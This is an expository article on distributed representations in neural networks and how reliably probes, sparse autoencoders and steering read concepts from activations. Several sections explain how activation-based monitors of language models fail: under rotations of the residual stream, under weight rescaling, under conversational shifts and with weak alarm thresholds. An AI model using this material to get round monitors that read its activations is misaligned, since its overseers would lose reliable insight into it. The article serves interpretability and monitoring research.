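# Distributed and Redundant Representations in Neural Networks and the Reliability of Reading Concepts from Activations

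## Activations, concepts and the methods that read them

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers set during training (the weights), and usually passes the result through a simple non-linear function. When the trained network runs on an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, called the layer's activation for that input. Nobody decides in advance what a unit should stand for, so interpretability researchers try to tell from the activations which concepts the network is using, for instance whether it treats a statement as true or a request as harmful.

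A growing part of this research is meant for monitoring language models. Reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, catches less as models do more of their work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason why the AI company Anthropic now treats methods that inspect activations directly as more urgent. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

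### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers that one can also picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The layers after that do not replace the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. If x₀ is the starting vector and fᵢ is what layer i adds, the vector after L layers is

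x = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between all the layers that does no processing itself. Attention layers also move information between tokens, so the vector at one token can hold information about earlier tokens. A last step turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

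The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the units that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. The stream therefore probably has too few dimensions for every concept to have its own.

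### Concepts as directions

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two basic ways for units to represent concepts. A local representation uses one unit per concept, while a distributed representation uses a pattern over many units for each concept, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Local representations are easier to understand, but one advantage of distributed representations is that they generalise without extra machinery. For example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Because the pattern for gorillas overlaps with the one for chimpanzees, this also changes the network's estimate of whether gorillas like onions.

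A layer with three units is enough to show the difference. Let the two concepts be "the request is in French" and "the request is harmful". A local code could put the first on unit 1 and the second on unit 2. A distributed code could instead use these two directions, each an arrow of length one:

- French: u = (2, 1, 2)/3
- harmful: v = (1, 2, −2)/3

Each concept now involves all three units. We read a concept from an activation x by taking the dot product of x with the concept's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With both concepts at strength 3 when present, four requests give the following results.

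| Request | Activation x | French reading x·u | Harm reading x·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| French, harmless | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| English, harmful | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 3 |
| French, harmful | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

Unit 3 alone cannot distinguish the first request from the last because it is zero for both, even though the two requests share neither concept. Unit 1 rises for both concepts and so distinguishes them poorly. The two readings are still exact because u and v are perpendicular (their dot product is zero), so neither concept affects the other's reading.

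Three dimensions allow only one more perpendicular direction, (2, −2, −1)/3, so a fourth concept has to overlap with at least one of the others. If "mentions a medicine" lies along (1, 0, 0), a request about aspirin could give the activation (3, 0, 0). The French reading is then 2 and the harm reading is 1, even though the request is in English and harmless. Researchers call these false readings interference. They result from superposition, the arrangement in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

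Choosing directions carefully reduces interference but cannot eliminate it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a lower bound on the squared overlaps between d directions of length one in m dimensions. Summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, they total at least d(d − m)/m. For four directions in three dimensions, the minimum is 4/3, which is reached when the directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron and every pair has an overlap of −1/3. A single concept at strength 3 then gives a reading of 3 on its own direction and −1 on each of the others, and a non-linear step that sets negative numbers to zero removes the errors. This correction fails when concepts occur together. If all four are present at equal strength, they add up to (0, 0, 0), the same activation as when none is present.

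Whether a network benefits from representing more concepts than it has dimensions depends on how often those concepts occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such representations. It trained small networks to compress five features (properties of the input) into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These were toy networks trained on synthetic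 data, and the paper says it is unclear how far the result carries over to real ones.

### Three ways to read a concept

A reader is any method that takes activations and reports a concept. The simplest is the linear probe, which computes a score

s = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights (one per unit) and b is a learned constant. To train one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, say harmful and harmless requests, runs the network on them and records the activations at one layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until high scores go with harmful requests and low scores with harmless ones. In the common version, logistic regression, the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, and the optimiser penalises confident mistakes heavily. The network itself stays as it was. The list w is the probe's estimate of the concept direction, and the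 test that counts is on inputs that the probe did not see in training.

The usual metric for such a test is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 3 and three harmless ones score 5, 1 and 0, there are nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. Eight are in the right order (only 3 against 5 is wrong), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

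AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but an alarm set to go off at 4.5 would then go off every time. Even without such a shift, a monitor with a high AUC can make a mediocre alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents, and on one data set a monitor that combined activations with observable signals reached an AUC of 0.957. With its threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught 64 percent of the cases it should have, short of the 80 percent the study had set in advance as the mark of a useful alarm. Activations did improve on the observable signals alone, so the probe was picking up useful information.

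A second kind of reader can be computed without an optimiser. Its direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) builds its reader this way, from a model's successful and failed attempts at the same problems. A natural threshold is the midpoint between the two class averages after projection onto the direction. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared this method with logistic probes on medical questions in several styles of writing. The two performed similarly in every style but one, where the difference of means did better in all four models, by 0.07 AUC on average.

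In the three-unit example, the harmful requests average (2, 2.5, −1) and the harmless ones (1, 0.5, 1). The difference is (1, 2, −2), which is exactly the harm direction, and the midpoint threshold is 4.5. This works because both classes contain French and English in equal parts. If all the harmful examples had been French and all the harmless ones English, the difference would have been (3, 3, 0), a blend of harm and French. On that direction, a harmless French request and a harmful English one both score 9, which is also the threshold, so the reader cannot separate them, even though it would have scored perfectly on its training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily detect a property that merely accompanies the concept in the examples.

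A low probe score is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss much of the information that an activation contains. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two independent concepts share a single dimension, x = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. If each concept is present 5 percent of the time, a probe that sets negative values to zero recovers about 95 percent of the variance in f₁. No linear probe recovers more than 50 percent, however rare the concepts are.

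Both of these methods need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network trained on a large pile of unlabelled activations, and it has two halves:

- encoder: z = σ(Ux + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, the columns of D, each scaled by its latent. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while limiting the number of active latents, either by penalizing their size or by keeping only the k largest. An ideal SAE for the three-unit layer would have one latent for each of the four concepts, and would code the activation (3, 3, 0) as "French at 3, harmful at 3" with the rest at zero.

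The latents have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns an activation directly into a description in words. The dictionary may also lack the wanted concept. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general web-style pretraining text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have one. SAEs also lose a good deal of information when they reconstruct activations. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

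### Changing an activation to see what follows

Methods that read activations detect correlations, so a probe can pick up a property that the network computes but never uses. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing an activation during a run and observing the output.

Ablation sets a unit to zero or to its average value, or removes a whole direction from the activation. For the harmful French request (3, 3, 0), removing the harm direction leaves (2, 1, 2), the activation of a harmless French request. Setting unit 1 to zero instead leaves (0, 3, 0), which lowers the French reading from 3 to 1 and the harm reading from 3 to 2. In a distributed code, ablating one unit weakens several concepts a little without removing any of them. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, ablating one neuron that detected French text raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million parameters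 by 8 percent. Ablating such a neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised it by only 0.2 percent. A neuron can detect French well and still have little effect on the output, perhaps because the same information is available elsewhere.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" as an example. A researcher runs the Italian prompt, saves the activation at one place, and inserts it at the same place in a run on the French prompt. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that place carries information about which country the prompt names. The test cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

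Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction v to an activation x, giving x + αv, and then continues the forward pass. Adding 3v to the harmless French request (2, 1, 2) gives (3, 3, 0), and if the network's refusals depend on that direction, it should now refuse. If steering changes the model's behaviour as predicted, that is much stronger evidence that the direction matters to the network than a high AUC would be.

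### When the activity changes and the behaviour does not

All these methods take a direction from one batch of activations and apply it to others, which assumes that the network keeps representing the concept in the same way. Suppose that the representation of harm in the three-unit layer moved from v to the spare direction (2, −2, −1)/3, and that later layers read it from there. The network would refuse the same requests as before, but a probe with w = (1, 2, −2) would give a harmful English request a score of 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 and classify it as harmless. If internal activity can change like this while behaviour stays the same, it is unclear what a reader's verdict establishes.

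A 2024 study of monitors that read activations proposed that neural representations are highly malleable, meaning that activations can change a great deal while behaviour stays the same. How much they can change, and how much this impairs the methods that read them, depends a lot on which of two things has happened.

In one case the weights change, because someone trains the network further, trains a second one from scratch, or rewrites the weights by hand. The move from v to the spare direction is an example, since the layers on both sides had to change for it to work. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's entire residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

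In the other case, the weights stay fixed and only the activity changes, because the input is different. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic-regression reader to tell factual from non-factual answers in the activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The reader separated the two cleanly at the start of a conversation, but a few turns after the user announced that it was "opposite day", it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. This shows that a reader can go wrong without any change to the network. The model's answers changed too, however, so the result does not show activity changing while behaviour stays the same.

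Developers know when a model's weights have changed and can test the reader again on labelled examples before relying on it. A shift under fixed weights gives them no signal to retest, so a reader that passed its test can fail later the same day, a few turns into a conversation with the same model.

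## Different internal activity, same input-output function

Two networks implement the same input-output function if they produce the same output for every possible input. The layers in between can still differ a great deal. Anyone who has the weights of a trained network can write down infinitely many others that compute the same function with different activations, without further training.

### Changing the coordinates of a hidden layer

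A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output computes the hidden activation h = W₁x and the output y = W₂h. Let W₁ be the identity matrix, which copies the input, and let W₂ = (1, 0), which copies the first hidden unit to the output. The input x = (2, 1) then gives h = (2, 1) and y = 2.

Now mix the two hidden units with an invertible matrix Q, and apply its inverse in the readout:

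Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and Q⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

The new first layer is QW₁ = Q and the new readout is W₂Q⁻¹ = (1, −1). The same input now gives h = (3, 1), and the output is 3 − 1 = 2, as before. The two networks give the same output for every input because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁.

Suppose that a researcher had fitted a probe to the original hidden layer to recover the first input. That probe is w = (1, 0), and in the new network it reads 3 when the right answer is 2. Fitting it again gives w = (1, −1), which is right for every input. Any probe w has a counterpart wQ⁻¹ that gives exactly the old scores, so an invertible change of coordinates cannot hide a concept from a linear probe that someone fits afresh. (Training that penalises large weights may do a little worse if Q has squeezed the relevant direction.)

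The difference of means can still fail after refitting. In the four examples below, the first input is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, while the second input varies independently.

| Concept | Original h | Reading by (1, 0) | New h | Reading by (1, 0) | Reading by (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | (2, 3) | 2 | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| present | (2, −3) | 2 | (−1, −3) | −1 | 2 |
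| absent | (0, 3) | 0 | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| absent | (0, −3) | 0 | (−3, −3) | −3 | 0 |

The class averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0) in both networks, so the difference of means points along (1, 0) in both. Its AUC falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the researcher recomputed the direction from the new activations. An optimiser would find (1, −1) and keep the AUC at 1. The difference of means depends on the angles between activations, which Q changes. A rotation would preserve those angles, so the AUC would stay at 1.

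### Which changes leave the function intact

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind. The paper uses the mathematical term "symmetry" for a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Q could be any invertible matrix because there was nothing non-linear between the two layers. If a ReLU is added there, which sets negative numbers to zero, the same Q no longer preserves the network's input-output function. For x = (2, −1), the original network's hidden activation after the ReLU is (2, 0), and its output is 2. In the mixed network, Q first turns (2, −1) into (1, −1), the ReLU turns that into (1, 0), and the output is 1.

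Two simpler changes do preserve the input-output function of a network with ReLUs. The first is reordering the units in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This works for any non-linear function that treats all units alike, and a layer with 1,024 units has 1,024! possible orders (a number with more than 2,600 digits). The second is multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), the unit becomes c times as active and the next layer receives the same signal. Both changes break a probe trained on the original activations, because reordering makes it apply its weights to the wrong units and rescaling gives some units too much or too little influence.

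The attention layers of a transformer have more freedom than that, because they contain pairs of matrices with nothing non-linear between them. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another from the dot product of a query vector q for the first and a key vector k for the second. The queries and keys affect the output only through this dot product. For q = (2, 1) and k = (1, 3), it is 5. Multiplying every query by the Q from above and every key by the transpose of Q⁻¹ changes these vectors to (3, 1) and (1, 2), but their dot product is still 5. The head also computes a value vector for each token, averages these, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. A change of coordinates in the values can be cancelled in the output matrix, as in the two-unit network.

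Rotary position embeddings, used in many recent models, restrict the first of these freedoms. They mark a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its queries and keys, and a change of coordinates has to be compatible with those rotations. Wang and Wang (2026) prove in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* that this typically leaves only a rotation and a rescaling of each pair. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free parameters in the query-key product drops from 64² = 4,096 to 64. Rotary embeddings don't affect the value-output freedom.

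Wang and Wang also prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, standard attention has no symmetries of its own other than these two and the reordering of heads. They count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. This agrees with the calculation for a typical model of that size, with 12 layers of 12 heads and 64 dimensions per head, which gives 12 × 12 × 2 × 64², or about 1.18 million. So roughly 1 percent of the parameters could vary without affecting the output. In pretrained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they confirmed that changes permitted by the symmetries preserve the outputs to machine precision, while changes that violate them cause large errors.

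Changing a network's weights can alter a measurement even when the predictions stay the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines the ranking of attention heads by their gradients, meaning how steeply the model's error changes as one adjusts a head's weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Kim proves that choosing a suitable c for each head can produce any ranking of the heads.

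In one test, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, and the gradient rankings picked 22 heads to remove from each. Four of the 22 heads differed between the versions. After the removal, one version was right on 94.84 percent of the validation examples and the other on 50.92 percent, which is about chance. This was the largest effect in 14 such tests, and Kim applied the rescaling deliberately. Eight public models Kim examined were already fairly close to balanced, needing factors between 0.84 and 1.08 to even out the paired weights.

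All the changes so far alter hidden units, queries, keys or values inside one layer. They don't change what the layer adds to the residual stream, so a probe on the stream gives the same scores.

### Rotating the residual stream

To change the activations in the stream itself, one has to change every layer at once. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that any rotation or reflection R works, on a condition about normalisation that comes up below. Their proof follows the vector through the network:

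1. The embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector, now supplies Rx₀ instead of x₀.
2. Each matrix that takes input from the stream becomes W_in Rᵀ. Because RᵀR is the identity, W_in RᵀRx = W_in x, and the layer computes with the same numbers as before.
3. Each matrix that writes to the stream becomes RW_out, so the layer adds Rf where it used to add f. The running sum is then R(x + f).
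4. The final matrix, which turns the stream into token scores, absorbs the last Rᵀ.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before the non-linear step and returns after it, so it does not have to be compatible with a ReLU or with attention. But all layers must use the same rotation R, because the stream is a sum, and a layer that still wrote in the old coordinates would add its contribution in the wrong direction.

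The condition concerns RMSNorm, a step that many transformers apply to the stream before each layer takes its input. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called the gain. A rotation preserves the vector's length, and therefore its root mean square, so the division causes no problem, but the gains do because each is tied to a particular coordinate.

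For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, to keep the numbers simple, and then applying gains of 2 and 1 gives (1.2, 0.8). Rotating the original vector by a quarter turn gives (4, −3), which the same normalisation turns into (1.6, −0.6). Rotating (1.2, 0.8) instead gives (0.8, −1.2), so the rotation and the normalisation do not commute. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating solves this, because it leaves a normalisation without gains and does not change the function. *QuaRot* (2024) does this first, then rotates language models so that they lose less accuracy when their numbers are rounded to four bits. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) avoids the problem by using a single gain for the whole vector.

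Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. This singles out the direction in the stream in which all entries are equal, and a general rotation would move that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by building the subtraction into the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream, so RMSNorm alone is enough.

Even then, the transformation cannot stretch some directions more than others, because the normalisation would divide by the wrong amount. The matrix Q from the worked example, for instance, turns (2, 1), with length √5, into (3, 1), with length √10. Scaling the entire stream by one factor is harmless because the normalisation divides that factor out.

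Engineers use these rotations to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model's activations so that most of the variation lies along a few coordinates, then delete the other coordinates. The method removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, while keeping 99 percent of its performance on a set of tasks. A monitoring team that fitted a probe to the original model and ran it on a rotated copy would get meaningless scores, even before any deletion. If the team knows R, it can easily fix the probe by replacing w with Rw, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x.

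### Comparing functions and comparing representations

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional similarity, meaning similar outputs, from representational similarity, meaning similar activations on the same inputs. If two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes only from the final step. But networks with different activations can still give the same outputs, as the rotated transformer shows.

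Researchers usually compare the relations between activations, because comparing activations number by number would make a network look different from its own rotated copy. They commonly use the representational similarity matrix (RSM), which has one row and one column per input. Each entry is the dot product of the activations for two inputs. If each column of H contains the activations for one input, the RSM is HᵀH. Rotating the activations by R gives (RH)ᵀ(RH) = HᵀRᵀRH = HᵀH, so the RSM stays the same.

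A general invertible matrix does change the cosine similarity between activations (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so that 1 means the same direction). In the two-unit network, the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.45 at the hidden layer. Applying Q turns them into (3, 1) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.89. Someone comparing the two layers would conclude that the second network represents these inputs as much more alike, although both networks compute the same function.

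Researchers disagree about whether a good measure should ignore such a change. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument that it should, because a following linear layer can always undo an invertible matrix. The objection is that such a measure can become useless when a layer has more units than there are test inputs, because it then treats all representations of full rank (those in which no input's activation is a linear combination of the others) as equivalent. Invertible linear changes also affect training. Many studies use measures that ignore only rotations and overall scale, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the RSMs of two networks after centring the activations and equals 1 for a perfect match.

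Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the activations at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and compared them with the originals. The total squared distance grew to about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1 for every rotation.

The same study also shows that representations can match closely even when the functions differ. When Han retrained a corrupted language model until its layers had a CKA of about 0.99 with the intact original, its perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's, and the two models almost never agreed on the most likely next token. Training on the original's outputs instead brought perplexity to within about 1 percent and agreement to 98 percent, with the layers no better aligned than before. One way a model can have high CKA but predict poorly is through a rotation of its activations, which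 CKA ignores but which ruins the output if the later weights do not undo it.

### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

A symmetry produces new networks from a given one. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe instead the full set of networks that solve a task, for networks simple enough to allow it. Their network has two layers and no non-linear step, ŷ = W₂W₁x, and its error is the average squared difference between ŷ and the target y. Provided that the hidden layer is not narrower than both the input and the output, a pair of weight matrices reaches the lowest possible error exactly when

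W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ

where Σₓₓ is the average of xxᵀ over the training data and Σᵧₓ is the average of yxᵀ. Braun and colleagues call the set of all such pairs the solution manifold. One can move around on it by inserting Q and Q⁻¹ as in the worked example, but this does not generally reach all of it, because the network also has a choice about inputs that it does not need.

If the target is the first input and the second also varies in the training data, a network with W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and one with W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] both solve the task with W₂ = (1, 0). For x = (2, 1), the first network has the hidden activation (2, 1) and the second has (2, 0). No invertible matrix maps the second network's activations to the first's for all inputs, and no probe can recover the second input from the second network, even after refitting. A network can also mix an irrelevant input into the unit that carries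 the relevant one, provided that the readout can subtract it. In the hidden layer after Q, for example, the first unit holds the sum of both inputs, and the readout (1, −1) subtracts the second. A third group of input directions never occurs in the training data, so training does not constrain what the network does with them.

Braun and colleagues sort the solutions into four classes, according to what else they minimise. Size here means the sum of the squared entries.

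| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden layer on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | size of the product W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | unique up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | unique up to rotation or reflection |

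Least-squares solutions give zero output for input directions that never occurred in training. On the training data, they have the same freedom as the general solutions. The last two classes are much narrower, as the smallest possible case shows. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can copy its input with any pair of weights w₁ = c, w₂ = 1/c. The total size c² + 1/c² is 100.01 for c = 10 and reaches its minimum of 2 at c = 1 or c = −1. Minimising size therefore determines the scale and leaves only the sign open. With more hidden units, the remaining freedom is a rotation or a reflection.

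Rotation does not affect the RSM, so the training data fully determine the RSM of the last two classes. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. In the first two classes, the RSM depends on the network's particular weights, so those representations are task-agnostic.

### An elephant and a random walk

Braun and colleagues showed how arbitrary a task-agnostic representation can be by drawing an elephant in one. Their network receives a random vector for each of 16 items, such as a pea, and must output a list of 31 ones and zeros giving the item's place in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal or a bird. The hidden layer has 16 units, so its activations for all 16 items form a 16-by-16 grid. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made this grid look like an elephant, then used gradient descent to reach an exact solution.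 The resulting network places every item correctly in the hierarchy, but the considerable structure in its RSM comes from the elephant picture.

In minimum representation-norm solutions of the same task, the grid looks like noise, but the RSM clearly shows the hierarchy, with higher similarity between items that are closer together in it. In minimum weight-norm solutions, the RSM mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the input codes.

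In a second experiment, Braun and colleagues moved a network across the solution manifold in 100 steps, each time adding a little random noise to the weights and then bringing them back to a solution. The output on the training data stayed the same throughout, but the hidden activations changed, and a linear decoder that was optimal at the first step rapidly got worse. Neuroscientists have found similar drift in animals, whose neural responses to a stimulus can change over time while their behaviour remains stable. The experiment shows that such drift need not mean that the function has changed.

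The decoder failed only because it was kept fixed while the activations changed. At every step, the network's own readout W₂ was a linear decoder that produced the right outputs from the current activations, so a newly fitted decoder would also have worked.

The wandering networks also revealed a problem with standard ways of comparing networks. One popular test measures how well one network's activations predict another's by linear regression. The score depended mainly on which classes of solution the two networks belonged to, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. A task-agnostic layer predicts other layers well because it retains irrelevant inputs, but a minimum-norm layer has discarded those inputs and predicts a task-agnostic layer poorly. During the walk, correlations between RSMs held steady when both networks were task-specific but fluctuated unpredictably when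 either was task-agnostic.

### Why only noise in the weights narrows the choice

Trained networks could still have similar representations if some codes work better than others. Braun and colleagues tested three advantages a code might have.

The first is good performance on new data. Performance on any data set depends on the outputs, which depend only on the product W₂W₁. If the elephant network and a tidy task-specific network have the same product, as they can, they generalise equally well.

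Robustness to noise in the inputs does not settle the matter either. If each input entry gets independent noise with variance σ², the expected error is

(σ²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

where ‖·‖² is the size as defined above. This again contains only the product. Input noise favours least-squares solutions, because they do not respond to directions that never occurred in training, but those solutions include task-agnostic ones.

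Noise in the weights does distinguish between codes with the same product. In the one-unit network, add noise e₁ to w₁ and e₂ to w₂, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the input 1, the output is

(w₂ + e₂)(w₁ + e₁) = w₂w₁ + w₁e₂ + w₂e₁ + e₁e₂

The large weight in one layer multiplies the noise in the other. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the expected squared error is about 0.02. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 it is about 1, or fifty times as much, even though the two networks are identical without noise. For the general case, with the noise in each layer scaled to suit the data, Braun and colleagues derive an expected error proportional to

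‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant

where X holds the training inputs, so that W₁X is the table of hidden activations. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise exactly this, and no other solutions do. Robustness to noise in the weights therefore forces a task-specific representation. It does not force one set of coordinates, because any rotation of the hidden layer is equally robust. Two networks selected in this way would have the same RSM, and a probe fitted to one could still fail completely on the other.

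### A ReLU network on handwritten digits

Nobody has fully described the solutions of non-linear networks, even those with two layers, so Braun and colleagues used constructed examples for these. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. The resulting RSM was task-specific and grouped images of the same digit together. They then optimised the network further until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

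This second elephant is weaker evidence than the first. The network had to preserve its top choice for each training image, but its exact scores could change, and so could its answers on other images. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried four stricter changes:

- rescaling units, as described above;
- adding units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights;
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
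- changing the incoming weights for input directions that never vary in the data, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image.

With changes of this kind they could again turn the task-specific RSM into a task-agnostic one, this time without altering the outputs.

In networks from eight random starts, the measured effects of noise matched the linear theory. Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Input noise hurt only the networks with altered weights for unused input directions, because it activates those directions. Weight noise did not hurt these networks, but it hurt the other three kinds. For example, an added unit with zero outgoing weights begins to affect the output once noise makes those weights non-zero. Of those three kinds, networks with duplicated units were hurt least, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

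### From possible networks to trained ones

These results show that a network can have a strange internal code and still behave perfectly, but they give little indication of how often training produces such a network. Braun and colleagues built the elephants on purpose, and their analysis doesn't address how a learning algorithm would reach a given solution. They point to evidence that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, which would favour the task-specific classes. Only experiments can settle whether training the same network repeatedly gives the same representation.

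The linear network can compute the same function after any invertible change to its hidden layer, whereas the exact symmetries described here allow only rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale in a transformer's residual stream. The transformer's changes preserve the angles between activations, so the logistic probe and the difference of means both regain their accuracy when refitted.

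Most of these changes also require several weight matrices to change together in exactly matching ways. In the worked example, putting Q into the first layer but leaving the readout at (1, 0) changes the output from 2 to 3. Random damage to the weights would almost never produce matching changes, and training would have to adjust the later layers to compensate for its changes to the earlier ones.

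Fixed weights cannot adjust to compensate for a change in the hidden activation. If the readout is (1, −1) and the activation moves from (3, 1) to (2, 1), the output falls from 2 to 1. A move from (3, 1) to (4, 2) leaves the output at 2 because the change, (1, 1), is orthogonal to the readout.

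## Whether repeated training yields the same representation

A number called the seed determines the random weights a network starts training with. Two runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks. Because of the symmetries in the weights, these networks *could* have very different activations and still behave alike. How much their activations differ in practice is an empirical question.

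SAEs add a separate source of variation because they also start from random weights. Two SAEs trained on identical activations from the same language model can learn different features. Comparing SAEs from two separately trained models mixes both kinds of variation, which has caused some confusion.

### Nine runs of one language model

The research group EleutherAI has published nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, each trained from a different seed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on the residual stream of one of them and applied it to the other eight. The measure of success was explained variance:

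EV = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average activation scores 0. On the other eight runs, the SAE's average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the place in the network, and it was negative from the third of the six layers onwards. A score of −2.11 means the squared error is more than three times the variance.

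McCann then ran pairs of networks on the same text and looked for the rotation (or reflection) R that best maps one set of activations onto the other. If the rows of A₁ and A₂ hold the centred activations of two runs, R minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖². This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of A₂ᵀA₁. For example, if two inputs have the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first run and (0, 2) and (−1, 0) in the second, a quarter turn clockwise maps the second pair onto the first exactly. With real activations the fit is only approximate, but after one such rotation the old SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99 on the other runs.

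The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512) = 32. So knowing where a concept lies in one run is essentially no help in finding it in another until someone has fitted R. Steering vectors had the same problem. McCann built three vectors, for concepts such as sentiment, from differences of means in one run and added them unchanged to the other runs, where they disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. McCann recommends rotating such vectors first, but the test on Pythia covered only unrotated ones.

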